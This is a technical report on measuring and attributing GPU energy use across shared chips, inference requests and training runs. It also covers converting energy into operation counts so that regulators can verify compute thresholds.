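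Even one workload on a whole GPU is hard to model precisely. Tran, Maiterth and Shin (2026) tested their model, Wattchmen, on 16 workloads, including scientific and machine-learning programs. Its average error was 14% on a V100, 11% on an A100 and 12% on an H100. Two earlier tools had average errors of 25% and 32% on the V100. A verifier predicting power for a shared chip would have to allow for similar errors as well as for the interaction between tenants.

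Another difficulty is that a provider's access to its own GPUs depends on the product it sells. The provider runs much of the software in managed machine-learning services, but it may have limited monitoring or none on infrastructure it rents out. *Untangling GPU Power Consumption* (2026), a paper from the EuroSys computer systems conference, proposes ways to estimate each job's energy in both cases. Its models indicate that small AI workloads benefit from sharing GPUs, and its data from a cluster of rented GPUs show that customers were not fully using the chips. Providers therefore have the most to gain from sharing when small jobs run on underused chips, which is also when they most need a way to divide the power among jobs.

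### Whole GPUs and large training runs

When a tenant rents a whole GPU, the entire reading belongs to that tenant, so no model is needed to divide it and the only error is the sensor's own. Alliance Doc's *Multi-Instance GPU*, a guide for users of research computing clusters, describes a job that averaged 100 watts on a full A100, only 50 more than the chip draws at idle. The guide treats the low reading as a sign that the job used little of the GPU's capacity, which would make it a good candidate for a partition.

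Large training runs are not suited to sharing a GPU. *Flex-MIG* (2025), a system for running one job across several partitions, is meant for small and medium models. It excludes long pretraining runs and large language models because these jobs already fill a whole GPU or need many GPUs at once. Such jobs leave the provider little spare capacity to sell to other customers.

Sharing would also be unusually disruptive for these runs because their GPUs work in step. If another workload slowed a few of the chips, the others would have to wait. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes how the power of a large synchronised job rises and falls together across neighbouring servers. The swings are visible at the rack, the data centre and the grid connection, where they can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts. A developer running a job like this typically rents whole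 servers in large blocks, so the provider can add up the readings for whole GPUs, or meter the racks, without estimating anyone's share of a chip.

However, the provider may not have the GPU readings. When it assigns a whole GPU directly to a tenant's virtual machine, the host's software loses access to the chip, and CEEMS notes that only the tenant's system can then read the GPU's power. A rack meter still works, but its reading includes the rest of the server.

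Even when a tenant rents whole GPUs, energy readings don't show how it divided them among its own jobs. A developer might train a model on a cluster at night and use the same chips to serve customers during the day. The readings would show how much energy the cluster used and when, but a verifier would need the developer's job schedule or other evidence to decide which hours to count as training.

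## The energy of an inference request

An operator that serves a hosted model has to divide energy among customers even when it has every GPU to itself. The serving software handles customers' requests in batches within a single process, so the GPU's activity data and power readings don't show how much each customer used. Partitioning the chip doesn't help, because the customers share the same model. Only the serving software has a record of each customer's use, since it can log the length of each request and which requests ran together.

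### From prompt to answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prompt processing, or prefill, it reads all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In generation, or decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every new token, and it spends much of its time waiting for them.

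*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* compares the phases using Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on an H200, a GPU similar to the H100 but with more memory. When the model read four 2,048-token prompts and wrote one token in reply to each, the GPU was busy 98% of the time and drew about 559 watts. With 128-token replies, it was busy 57% of the time and drew 273 watts. Generation still used most of the energy because it took so long. For a batch of 16 such prompts, total energy rose from 1,028 joules with one-token replies to 11,455 joules with 512-token replies.

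Operators batch requests because fetching the parameters takes about the same energy whether the chip serves one customer or thirty. Most serving software now uses continuous batching, in which a new request joins the batch as soon as there is room. The other requests in the batch can therefore change several times while the model is generating an answer.

Caching makes the energy a request uses depend on earlier requests too. The server stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed to avoid recomputing them at every step. It can also keep these results for later requests. If a customer asks a second question about the same long document, the server can skip most of the prompt processing, so the second question uses much less energy than the first.

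Operators also keep machines ready for busy periods, because customers won't wait in a queue the way a training job can. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated a data centre using records of 98,000 batch jobs and 44 million requests to Microsoft's language-model services. Inference had priority on the GPUs, and queued batch jobs used whatever capacity it left idle. An operator that fills its spare capacity this way has less idle energy to spread over its customers' requests, so its energy per request falls even though it handles the requests the same way.

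### Dividing a batch by tokens and phase

The simplest rule divides a server's energy in proportion to tokens. A better one gives prompt tokens and generated tokens different weights:

request i's energy = E × (a × pᵢ + b × dᵢ) ÷ Σ (a × pⱼ + b × dⱼ)

E is the energy the server used over some period, pᵢ is the number of prompt tokens it processed for request i (excluding cached ones), and dᵢ is the number of tokens it generated. The sum runs over all requests in the period. The weights a and b are the energy used to process one prompt token and to generate one token.

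Suppose two requests together use 1,000 joules. One has an 8,000-token document and a 100-token summary, and the other has a 500-token question and a 500-token answer. Dividing the energy in proportion to total tokens assigns 890 joules to the summary request and 110 to the question request. If a generated token uses ten times as much energy as a prompt token, the shares become 621 and 379 joules.

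Luo and colleagues found a similar distortion in real measurements. In their most extreme case, one request in a batch of eight had a prompt of 8,254 tokens. Dividing the energy in proportion to tokens assigned that request 2,528 of the batch's 3,601 joules, although its Shapley value was 975 joules. The errors were much smaller for ordinary chat requests because those requests resembled one another.

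Good weights for the formula are hard to find. When Luo and colleagues chose a and b to fit the total energy of whole batches, the formula still assigned about 18% of the energy to the wrong requests, compared with 22% for a plain token count. They then trained a simple model on Shapley values measured by replaying batches. It used only token counts and each request's size relative to its batch, and it misassigned about 6% of the energy, or 9% with continuous batching. An operator could do the replays once on a spare machine and apply the trained model to live traffic. However, the tests covered at most 16 requests at a time, and commercial batches can be much larger.

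### The same request in a small batch and a large one

The weights are hard to set partly because they depend on batch size. In an invented example, every request in a batch has a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. Prompt processing uses 0.02 joules per token. Each generation step uses 3 joules to fetch the parameters, plus 0.05 joules for each request in the batch.

| | Batch of 2 | Batch of 32 |
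|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing (J) | 40 | 640 |
| 300 generation steps (J) | 930 | 1,380 |
| Whole batch (J) | 970 | 2,020 |
| Each request (J) | 485 | 63 |

The request uses nearly eight times as much energy in the small batch, although the customer sends and receives the same text. A generated token uses about 78 times as much energy as a prompt token in the small batch and 7 times as much in the large one. An operator that set its token weights during a busy hour would misjudge the energy shares of long and short prompts at night.

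### What recent measurements found

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs* reports real differences of this size. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran five small models on single H100 and H200 GPUs, in batches of up to 16. They used random tokens as prompts and stopped the models from ending their answers early, so that every run had an exact length. After ten warm-up runs, they did ten more and calculated the energy of the last five from the GPU's cumulative counter. They included the power a GPU draws while idle with a model loaded, which Luo and colleagues subtract.

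With 512-token prompts and ten-token answers on the H200, Llama-3.2-1B used 2.43 joules per generated token for a single request and 0.39 in a batch of 16. For OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), the energy per token fell from 22.5 joules to 1.8. The saving shrank with longer prompts, because each request has its own prompt to process and its own stored results to read. With 4,096-token prompts, batching reduced Llama-3.2-1B's energy per token for short answers by a factor of only 1.17.

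Very long answers used disproportionately more energy. In a batch of 16, Llama-3.2-3B used 0.34 joules per token for 128-token answers and 1.6 for 8,192-token answers, so an answer 64 times as long used about 300 times as much energy. An estimate that assumes a fixed number of joules per token would miss this increase.

The same study models a batch's energy as a fixed amount plus a constant amount for each generation step. It fitted this formula only to answers of 10 to 512 tokens. In the reported examples, the formula was within 0.5% at 512 tokens but was off by up to 39% at 10. It does not hold for very long answers, because each step uses more energy as the answer gets longer. The absolute figures are probably too high for a commercial service, since most of the tests did not use optimised serving software. Switching to a more efficient routine for one part of the calculation cut Llama-3.2-3B's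 energy per token by 13 to 52%.

The ML.ENERGY benchmark comes closer to commercial conditions. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) report its latest results, from tests of 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and newer B200 GPUs. They ran the language models on vLLM, a popular serving program. Once the batch was full, they measured the GPUs' energy use and divided it by the number of tokens generated. Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

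The type of task mattered even more. Models used an average of 4,625 joules (about 1.3 watt-hours) to reason at length about a hard science problem and answer it, compared with 184 joules for a response in ordinary conversation. Qwen 3 32B, which can answer with or without this reasoning, shows where the difference comes from.

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
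| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average tokens generated | 627 | 7,035 |
| Energy per token (J) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per response (J) | 95 | 2,192 |

The reasoning responses were 11 times as long, and each of their tokens used about twice as much energy. Long responses fill the GPU's memory with stored results, which leaves room for fewer requests in the batch.

Chung and colleagues count only GPU energy at full load, so their results leave out periods of lower load and the energy used by the rest of the server. *Where Does the Energy Go?* covers both in a test that sent chat requests to one server at increasing rates.

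| Requests per second | Server power (W) | Tokens per second | Energy per token (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

Between the lowest and highest rates, output nearly quadrupled while power rose by only 16%, so the server's power was a poor indicator of how much work it was doing. The GPUs accounted for less than 60% of the power at every rate, so a GPU-only figure would leave out more than 40% of this server's energy.

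Published estimates range from 0.3 to 3 watt-hours or more per request, according to The Decoder. Much of this spread comes from differences in batching and in what researchers count. The AI Energy Score, a well-known benchmark, processes one request at a time to make models easy to compare, so its figures are a poor guide to the energy a busy service uses.

### What providers have disclosed

Google has published the most detailed account by a large provider. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the energy of the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They identified every model that serves the app, including the smaller ones that classify and route prompts, and matched the models to machines. They then added up the machines' power readings over at least a day:

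energy per prompt = Σ (machine power × hours assigned × PUE) ÷ number of prompts

| Component | Full method (Wh) | Narrow method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | – |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | – |
| Cooling and power overhead | 0.02 | – |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Without idle machines and overhead, the full figure would be 0.20. The narrow method, which imitates earlier benchmarks, leaves out both of these and the host processors, and it uses only the most efficient 10% of data centres. Using only those data centres is enough to lower the chips' figure from 0.14 to 0.10. Both methods exclude training, customers' own devices and the network outside the data centre.

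Elsworth and colleagues calculate Google's median energy per prompt in an unusual way. They average the energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. They prefer this to a mean because a few prompts, with long texts or on little-used models, use a disproportionate amount of energy. The result reasonably describes a typical prompt but is a poor basis for estimating total energy use. Suppose one model serves 60% of prompts at 0.2 watt-hours each, another serves 30% at 0.3, and a third serves 10% at 5. The median by Google's method is 0.2 watt-hours and the mean is 0.71. At a billion prompts a day, the service would use 710 megawatt-hours daily, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give only 200.

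Outsiders can check some of Google's arithmetic. Multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the company's stated 94 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour gives 0.023 grams, which matches the electricity emissions it reports for the prompt. This shows that the figures are consistent, but it doesn't verify the power readings or the number of prompts. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that Google's paper never precisely defines a prompt.

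The figure also dates from May 2025 and could easily have changed a great deal since, because energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in the year before. Google still uses the May 2025 data in *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a page that links to its 2026 environmental report, and notes there that nobody has independently verified the estimates. The figure covers only text. In Chung and colleagues' tests, generating one video took between 7 and 322 watt-hours of GPU energy, depending on the model.

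Other providers have disclosed less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, in a post that Willison quotes. "Average" suggests a mean, which would be more useful than Google's median for estimating a total. But Altman did not explain how OpenAI calculated the number or whether it included idle machines and cooling, so outsiders cannot check it. Elsworth and colleagues cite 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token response from the French developer Mistral. Converting those emissions into energy would require knowing the electricity's carbon intensity and what else the assessment covered.

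In October 2026 the Swedish host Berget AI began showing customers the emissions of each request. According to Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), the calculation accounts for the model, the time of day and any cached part of the prompt. On the same hardware, one request to Kimi K3, an open model, typically emits 0.4 grams of CO₂ in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas. The difference comes from the power grids and does not mean that the request uses more energy in Texas. The method is public, so outsiders can examine the calculation, but they still have to trust the operator's data.

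Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how its own models compare in energy use. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimates these differences with a system called CLEER. The company measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs. To estimate energy use for closed models other than Google's Gemini, it matched them to open models that perform similarly. It estimates that the same task can use more than 30 times as much energy on one model as on another, and that a typical session with an AI agent uses 27 times as much as a typical chat.

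Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* can't be used to confirm what providers disclose, because it is calibrated with their disclosures. Its Gemini estimates start from Google's own figure for chip energy, because outsiders have no tool for measuring the energy use of the Google-designed chips that run Gemini. The dashboard also assumes a PUE of 1.45 by default to account for the energy used by the building. This makes an estimate a third higher than it would be with 1.09, the average Google reports for its data centres.

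### What a rule on inference compute would need

Energy per request is useful to a customer comparing services or a regulator designing an energy label. A service's total energy is easier to obtain, because the operator can add up the readings from its machines without dividing the energy among requests. Both quantities differ from a count of operations. In the batch example, the request needs about the same number of operations in both batches, but its energy differs by a factor of nearly eight.

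A rule that capped inference compute, or required operators to report it above some threshold, would need the total number of operations over a stated period. An operator could calculate this from its token logs and the size of each model. The total would have to leave out cached tokens and include supporting models and discarded work. Some services, for example, use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and the large model to check them, and the wrong guesses take computation but never reach the customer.

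Total energy could be used to check that count, but only alongside records of how heavily the machines were loaded. The server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* used about three times as much energy per token at its lightest load as at its heaviest. Energy per request would add little, and multiplying a median energy per request by the number of requests would not give a reliable total.

Regulators might instead want to limit or monitor how much computation a model spends on a single task, since longer reasoning can make the same model more capable. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, raising the reasoning limit of Qwen3-8B from 64 to 1,024 tokens increased its score on a mathematics benchmark from 26% to 69% and multiplied the energy used per answer by more than seven. To apply such a rule, regulators would need to know the number of operations in the largest requests, which a median or mean doesn't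 show.

The closest American proposal would cover whole sites. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) describes a bill introduced in Congress in March 2026 that would make data centres report their energy use and environmental impact. A site's total would include any training done there, so a regulator interested in inference would still have to separate its energy use from that of training.

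## Converting energy into operations

Compute thresholds are expressed in operations, so comparing a training run's energy use with a threshold requires converting joules into operations. The conversion depends on the energy used per operation, which on one type of GPU can vary by a factor of two within a single number format and by a factor of 25 across formats. Both variations are far larger than the likely sensor error in a month-long run.

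### The formula

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a small amount of capacitance (the capacity to hold electric charge), and the energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance and to the square of the supply voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for a chip's total power:

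P = α × C × V² × f + P₀

C is the capacitance of all the chip's logic, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage, and f is the number of clock cycles per second. P₀ is the power not used for computation, such as current leaking through transistors, cooling, and always-on circuits.

A chip that completes n operations per cycle performs F = n × f operations per second. Replacing f with F ÷ n gives

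P = rF + P₀, where r = α × (C ÷ n) × V²

The quantity r is the energy per operation, in joules. The clock speed has dropped out because a faster clock performs more operations per second without changing what each one uses. It still has an indirect effect, since a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster. Over t seconds the chip uses r × operations + P₀ × t joules. If E is that total, then

operations = (E − P₀ × t) ÷ r

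Suppose an A100 draws 400 watts while performing 200 trillion operations per second, and 80 of those watts are P₀. Dividing the other 320 watts by 200 trillion gives an r of 1.6 trillionths of a joule, or 1.6 picojoules (pJ), per operation. At half the speed, the chip would draw 160 + 80 = 240 watts. r would still be 1.6 pJ, but the total energy per operation would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 pJ, because fewer operations per second would share the same P₀.

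Leaving out the baseline power, P₀, can make an estimate far too low. *FCDC* (2026), a paper on experimental memory hardware, reports the energy that one part of a language model used on an NVIDIA A40 GPU. The measured energy was 20 to 1,800 times the amount calculated from arithmetic and memory traffic alone, mostly because of the GPU's baseline power.

P₀ also varies, so a verifier could not simply look up one value and subtract it. Kimpson and colleagues took 25 power readings of an idle A100. The lowest was 62.9 watts, before any program had loaded, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after a heavy job. Over 10 million GPU-hours, that difference would add up to 0.33 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

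### Why energy per operation varies

The number format has the largest effect on energy per operation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and a GPU's specialised matrix units can also complete many more 8-bit operations in a cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues changed only the format on an A100, the format that used the most energy per operation typically used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least.

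The energy per operation depends on the data values, because a circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change. A GPU that multiplies zeros by zeros performs the full number of operations, but few of its transistors switch. In the A100 tests, changing only the data changed the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.9.

Moving data can use much more energy than calculating with it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates inference energy from a formula, assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ for each 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit it reads from memory. Reading one 16-bit parameter then uses 187 pJ, about as much as 360 operations. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so reading the parameter adds about 93 pJ per operation if the chip uses it for a single token, but only 0.09 pJ if the chip uses it for 1,000 tokens before reading it again. Training and large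 inference batches reuse parameters heavily, so energy is a much better guide to the number of operations there than when a model generates text for one customer at a time.

Kimpson and colleagues found that reading data from the A100's main memory instead of its on-chip cache raised the energy per operation by only 4%, because their large matrix multiplications reused each number so often. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Joule is FLOP* that data movement still accounted for 17.9% of the energy of a large 8-bit matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's newer B200. Rewriting the program to move less data cut the energy of the same multiplication by about 5.5%.

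The effect of voltage is harder to estimate. r depends on the square of the voltage, so moving from 10% below a chip's usual voltage to 10% above it would raise r by a factor of about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that figure because their computing platform did not let them control the clock. Liu and colleagues measured how voltage varies with clock speed on the B200 and found that it is nearly constant at low speeds and rises steeply near the maximum.

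The B200 often reaches its 1,000-watt power limit during heavy matrix work and lowers its clock speed to stay within it. The power reading then stays at about 1,000 watts whether the program is efficient or wasteful. An efficient program finishes sooner, so the chip can perform more operations in an hour with the same energy.

### What the A100 measurements imply

Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects together by multiplying 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on one A100. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, so dividing the energy the GPU uses for one multiplication by that number gives the energy per operation. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two ways of supplying the data and six kinds of data, repeating each multiplication for about a second and a half at a time.

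At 16-bit precision, which is common in AI training, the results ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. Across all formats, they ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. The table applies these figures to a training run whose GPUs used 4 GWh, or 1.44 × 10^13 joules.

| Matrix multiplication on an A100 | Energy per operation (pJ) | Operations from 4 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, all zeros | 0.786 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
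| 16-bit, lowest | 1.10 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit, highest | 2.19 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 32-bit, data chosen to switch as many bits as possible | 19.5 | 7.4 × 10^23 |

Even if the verifier knew that the whole run used 16-bit numbers, the estimate would range from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which includes the European threshold of 10^25. The lower end is more plausible for real training because, in the tests, random numbers resembling the contents of a real model used nearly as much energy as the most demanding data. Multiplying zeros used the least energy, but a developer has no reason to do that.

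These were matrix-multiplication tests on one GPU type, and a real model also does other work between multiplications. The same researchers took one layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B, converted most of it to 8-bit numbers, and ran it on real text. They measured how much the GPU's energy use rose as they added more of this work to a fixed ten-second period. This method excludes the chip's idle power. The layer used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ per operation, depending on the shape of the input, while multiplying 8-bit zeros used only 0.53 pJ by the same method. If a 16-bit training run also used more energy per operation than multiplications alone, even 6.6 × 10^24 operations would be too high an estimate.

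Knowing how long the chips ran would narrow the range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. Suppose the register shows that the 4 GWh came from 10 million A100-hours. At their theoretical peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the chips could not have performed more than 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which would rule out the top of the energy-based range. At 247 trillion per second, the fastest 16-bit speed in the A100 tests, they would have performed 8.9 × 10^24. But the theoretical peak doubles for 8-bit numbers, so calculating this limit also requires knowing the number format.

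### Operations executed and operations required

Even an exact value of r would give the number of operations the chips executed, whereas developers often declare the number that training the model mathematically requires. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calls the first count "hardware FLOPs" and the second "model FLOPs".

The largest planned difference usually comes from saving memory. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes the data, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Together they take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, according to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, which may not all fit in the GPUs' memory, so developers can discard them and recalculate them when needed. Doing this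 for the whole model adds a forward pass to each step, so the chips execute four forward passes' worth of operations instead of three, or 33% more.

Recalculating only part of the model's attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, adds much less. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* approximates the ratio of executed to required operations in this case as

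1 + s ÷ 6h

where s is the number of tokens in each training text and h is the model's width, the quantity of numbers that represent each token. With 4,096 tokens and a width of 12,288, the chips execute about 5.6% more operations than the model requires.

Padding also adds operations, because GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill any incomplete tile with zeros, which they multiply like other numbers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found that padding adds 2 to 3% on average for large matrices whose sizes suit the hardware and about 5% for large matrices of arbitrary size. It can add more than 50% for very small matrices, but large-model training rarely uses those.

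Chips also repeat work after failures. A large run periodically saves its state in a checkpoint, and when a chip or network link fails, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and a failure occurs every seven hours, the run loses an average of half an hour of progress per failure, so the chips execute about 7% of the operations twice. The chips also use energy while the software restarts, though they perform almost no operations during that time.

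A run declared at 10^25 operations may therefore have executed 1.5 × 10^25. Full recomputation raises the count to 1.33 × 10^25, 5% padding to 1.4 × 10^25, and the repeated work to 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration could still be honest, since the European Commission's guidelines let providers leave out calculations repeated to save memory. In the 4 GWh example, dividing the 16-bit range by 1.5 gives 4.4 to 8.7 × 10^24 required operations, which is entirely below the European threshold. A verifier who didn't know whether the developer had used recomputation could not tell which of the two ranges to use.

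Chips sometimes execute operations in a different number format from the one required. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a method that replaces one 32-bit matrix multiplication with nine 16-bit ones. On NVIDIA's GB200, the method was about 40% more energy-efficient than multiplying the 32-bit matrices directly. The chip executed about nine times as many multiplications but used less energy, so an estimate that assumed 32-bit arithmetic would miss most of those multiplications.

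A developer's own count can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the operation counts reported by the company's training software with readings from the chips' activity counters for 608 training jobs. Faulty formulas had inflated the reported counts in 82 of them. In one job on 288 GPUs, the software used four times the true width for parts of the model and overstated the operations by a factor of about three. An energy-based estimate would probably have exposed an error that large, but not one of 30%.

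### Utilisation

Chips use energy even while waiting, so the conversion also depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that a job reaches. Pedersen and colleagues regard 35 to 50% as healthy for training, but they found an average of about 20% when they reviewed several large NVIDIA clusters. Among the 608 jobs, average utilisation was 35% for those on 1,024 GPUs and 13.6% for those on 5,888.

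The A100 tests kept the chip almost constantly busy, so they are a poor guide to jobs like these. Suppose a training run's A100s average 350 watts each while reaching 40% of their 16-bit peak, or about 125 trillion operations per second. They would use 2.8 pJ per operation, which is outside the measured 16-bit range, and 4 GWh would power 5.1 × 10^24 operations. If utilisation fell to 20% and power to 300 watts, they would use 4.8 pJ per operation, and the same energy would power only 3.0 × 10^24 operations.

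Low utilisation can have trivial causes. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics project in which someone had left a debugging option on, and 256 H100s spent most of each training step waiting for unnecessary checks. Turning it off raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5. Until then, the run would have used considerably more energy for the same amount of training, and a verifier who assumed normal utilisation would have overestimated how many operations it performed.

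Power readings alone don't reliably distinguish a busy chip from a waiting one. A waiting chip usually draws less power, but so does a busy chip that is processing data that switches few bits or running at a lower voltage. Activity counters measure utilisation more directly. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum. This requires no energy data, but converting the result into operations requires knowing the number format, because an H100's matrix units perform twice as many 8-bit operations per cycle as 16-bit ones.

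### Estimators tested on training workloads

The variation in energy per operation matters less if the verifier can first calibrate an estimator on similar workloads. In 2026 a researcher tested this on two linked V100s, using the formula above with r and P₀ fitted to training runs with known operation counts. The runs trained small language models on random text and varied in model size, depth and batch size. The researcher discarded three configurations that left the GPUs too idle and ran each of the remaining 88 ten times.

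The researcher fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with different splits. The true operation counts came from software that calculates them from the sizes of the matrices a program multiplies.

| Estimator on two V100s | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs | 15.1% |
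| Linear formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three kinds of reading | 10.4% |

Surprisingly, adding memory and traffic readings made the linear formula worse. This may be partly because the memory reading measured only how often the memory was active, not how much data it moved. The neural network probably did better because it could learn nonlinear relationships, such as energy per operation rising as jobs get smaller.

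An earlier version, tested on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts, had an even lower mean error of 4.5% over 21 configurations. However, 59% of the random splits included at least one workload with an error above 10%. The lower mean error does not mean that the method works better on small chips, because this test used a single small GPU and fewer configurations.

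The errors of 10 to 13% are much smaller than the factor of two in the A100 tests, but they come from V100 runs in which r could hardly vary. All of those runs used 16-bit numbers, random text and the same training program, and they all kept both GPUs busy. The results show that a calibrated estimator can be fairly accurate for ordinary training jobs that resemble its calibration runs. On workloads designed to make the estimator inaccurate, the median error rose to about 25%.

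### New chips and larger clusters

Calibration carries over well between GPUs of the same model. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the highest and lowest values agreed to within 2 to 3%. A verifier could probably calibrate a few chips and apply the result to thousands of the same model, as long as all the chips ran similar work with similar cooling.

An energy-per-operation figure measured on one GPU generation can be badly wrong for another. The energy that Liu and colleagues report for an 8-bit multiplication on the B200 works out to about 0.37 pJ per operation, less than half the lowest 8-bit figure for the A100, even though the A100 was multiplying zeros. At that rate, 4 GWh would correspond to 3.9 × 10^25 operations. A verifier who applied the A100's 16-bit figures to a B200 cluster running 8-bit work would report at most a third as many operations,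 and possibly only a sixth.

Even on one B200, a single value of r is a rough guide. When Liu and colleagues predicted the energy use of matrix-heavy programs by assuming a fixed energy per operation, the average error was 5.9% and the maximum was 25%. Their own model, which accounts for data movement and voltage, reduced these errors to 0.7% and 2.4%. But it requires detailed records of the chip's activity and must be fitted to each individual card and to the kind of data the card will process.

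The calibration runs also have to last long enough for the chip's power limit to take effect. For the first few hundred milliseconds of heavy work, a B200 can draw about 1,100 watts and run 13 to 21% faster than it does under that limit. Liu and colleagues report that Wattchmen, the power model that Tran and colleagues had tested on older GPUs, overestimated energy on the B200 by 21%. Its calibration used small tests that ran at higher clock speeds than the chip can sustain in real work.

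Random differences between chips average out better across thousands of GPUs than across two, but a large cluster also adds waiting and communication that a small test would not include. An A100 that draws 400 watts at 200 trillion operations per second uses 2.0 pJ per operation in total. If the same chip in a large cluster spends a fifth of its time waiting and draws 200 watts while it waits, it averages 360 watts and 160 trillion operations per second, or 2.25 pJ per operation. An estimator calibrated on the busy chip would overstate the cluster's operations by 12.5%.

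Activity counters have been accurate at this scale. Pedersen and colleagues report that, for jobs on 768 or more GPUs, utilisation from the counters differed from the software's figure by less than five percentage points on average. A five-point gap is small for a job at 35% utilisation but large for one at 13.6%, although the jobs on 5,888 GPUs came within 1.5 points. The V100 and Jetson estimators have no comparable results from large clusters. Kimpson and colleagues also derive a bound on how many undeclared operations a power reading could miss, but only for a single GPU, and they leave the case of many GPUs open.

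The most practical solution is to calibrate on the cluster itself. A cooperative developer could count the required operations in a few hours of its training run, measure the energy over the same period, and use the ratio for the rest of the run. The ratio would include the effects of the data, recomputation, padding and waiting. The developer would need to recalibrate after each change to the number format or the software. In a run on 6,144 GB200s that Pedersen and colleagues monitored for about 30 days, the developers switched several times between a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers and 16-bit numbers alone while looking for faults.

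## Telling training from inference by power use

A verifier can use a count of a cluster's operations to confirm a training declaration only if the operations were training. A company that uses the same chips for training and inference could report a month of training as a month of inference. To detect this, the verifier has to find out what kind of work the chips ran as well as how much.

Second-to-second changes in power are more useful than total energy for telling training from inference. Training jobs on the Brookhaven server drew anywhere from 4.7 to 7.9 kilowatts, so a reading of 5 kilowatts might come from training or from a busy inference service.

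### Why training has a rhythm

Most large training runs are synchronous. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others so that they all update the model in the same way. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU can run close to its maximum rated power while it computes and fall close to idle power during the exchange. No GPU can start the next step until every GPU has finished computing, so they all switch between high and low power together, as *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains.

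The cycle often takes about a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites reports from grid monitors that link AI data centres to oscillations near that rate. But Choukse and colleagues give a range from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) analysed power logs from three training jobs, in which each step took 10 to 16 seconds. In one of these jobs, a fine-tuning run, 16 H100s together drew about 11 kilowatts for nearly six seconds and then about 8.6 kilowatts for four and a half seconds.

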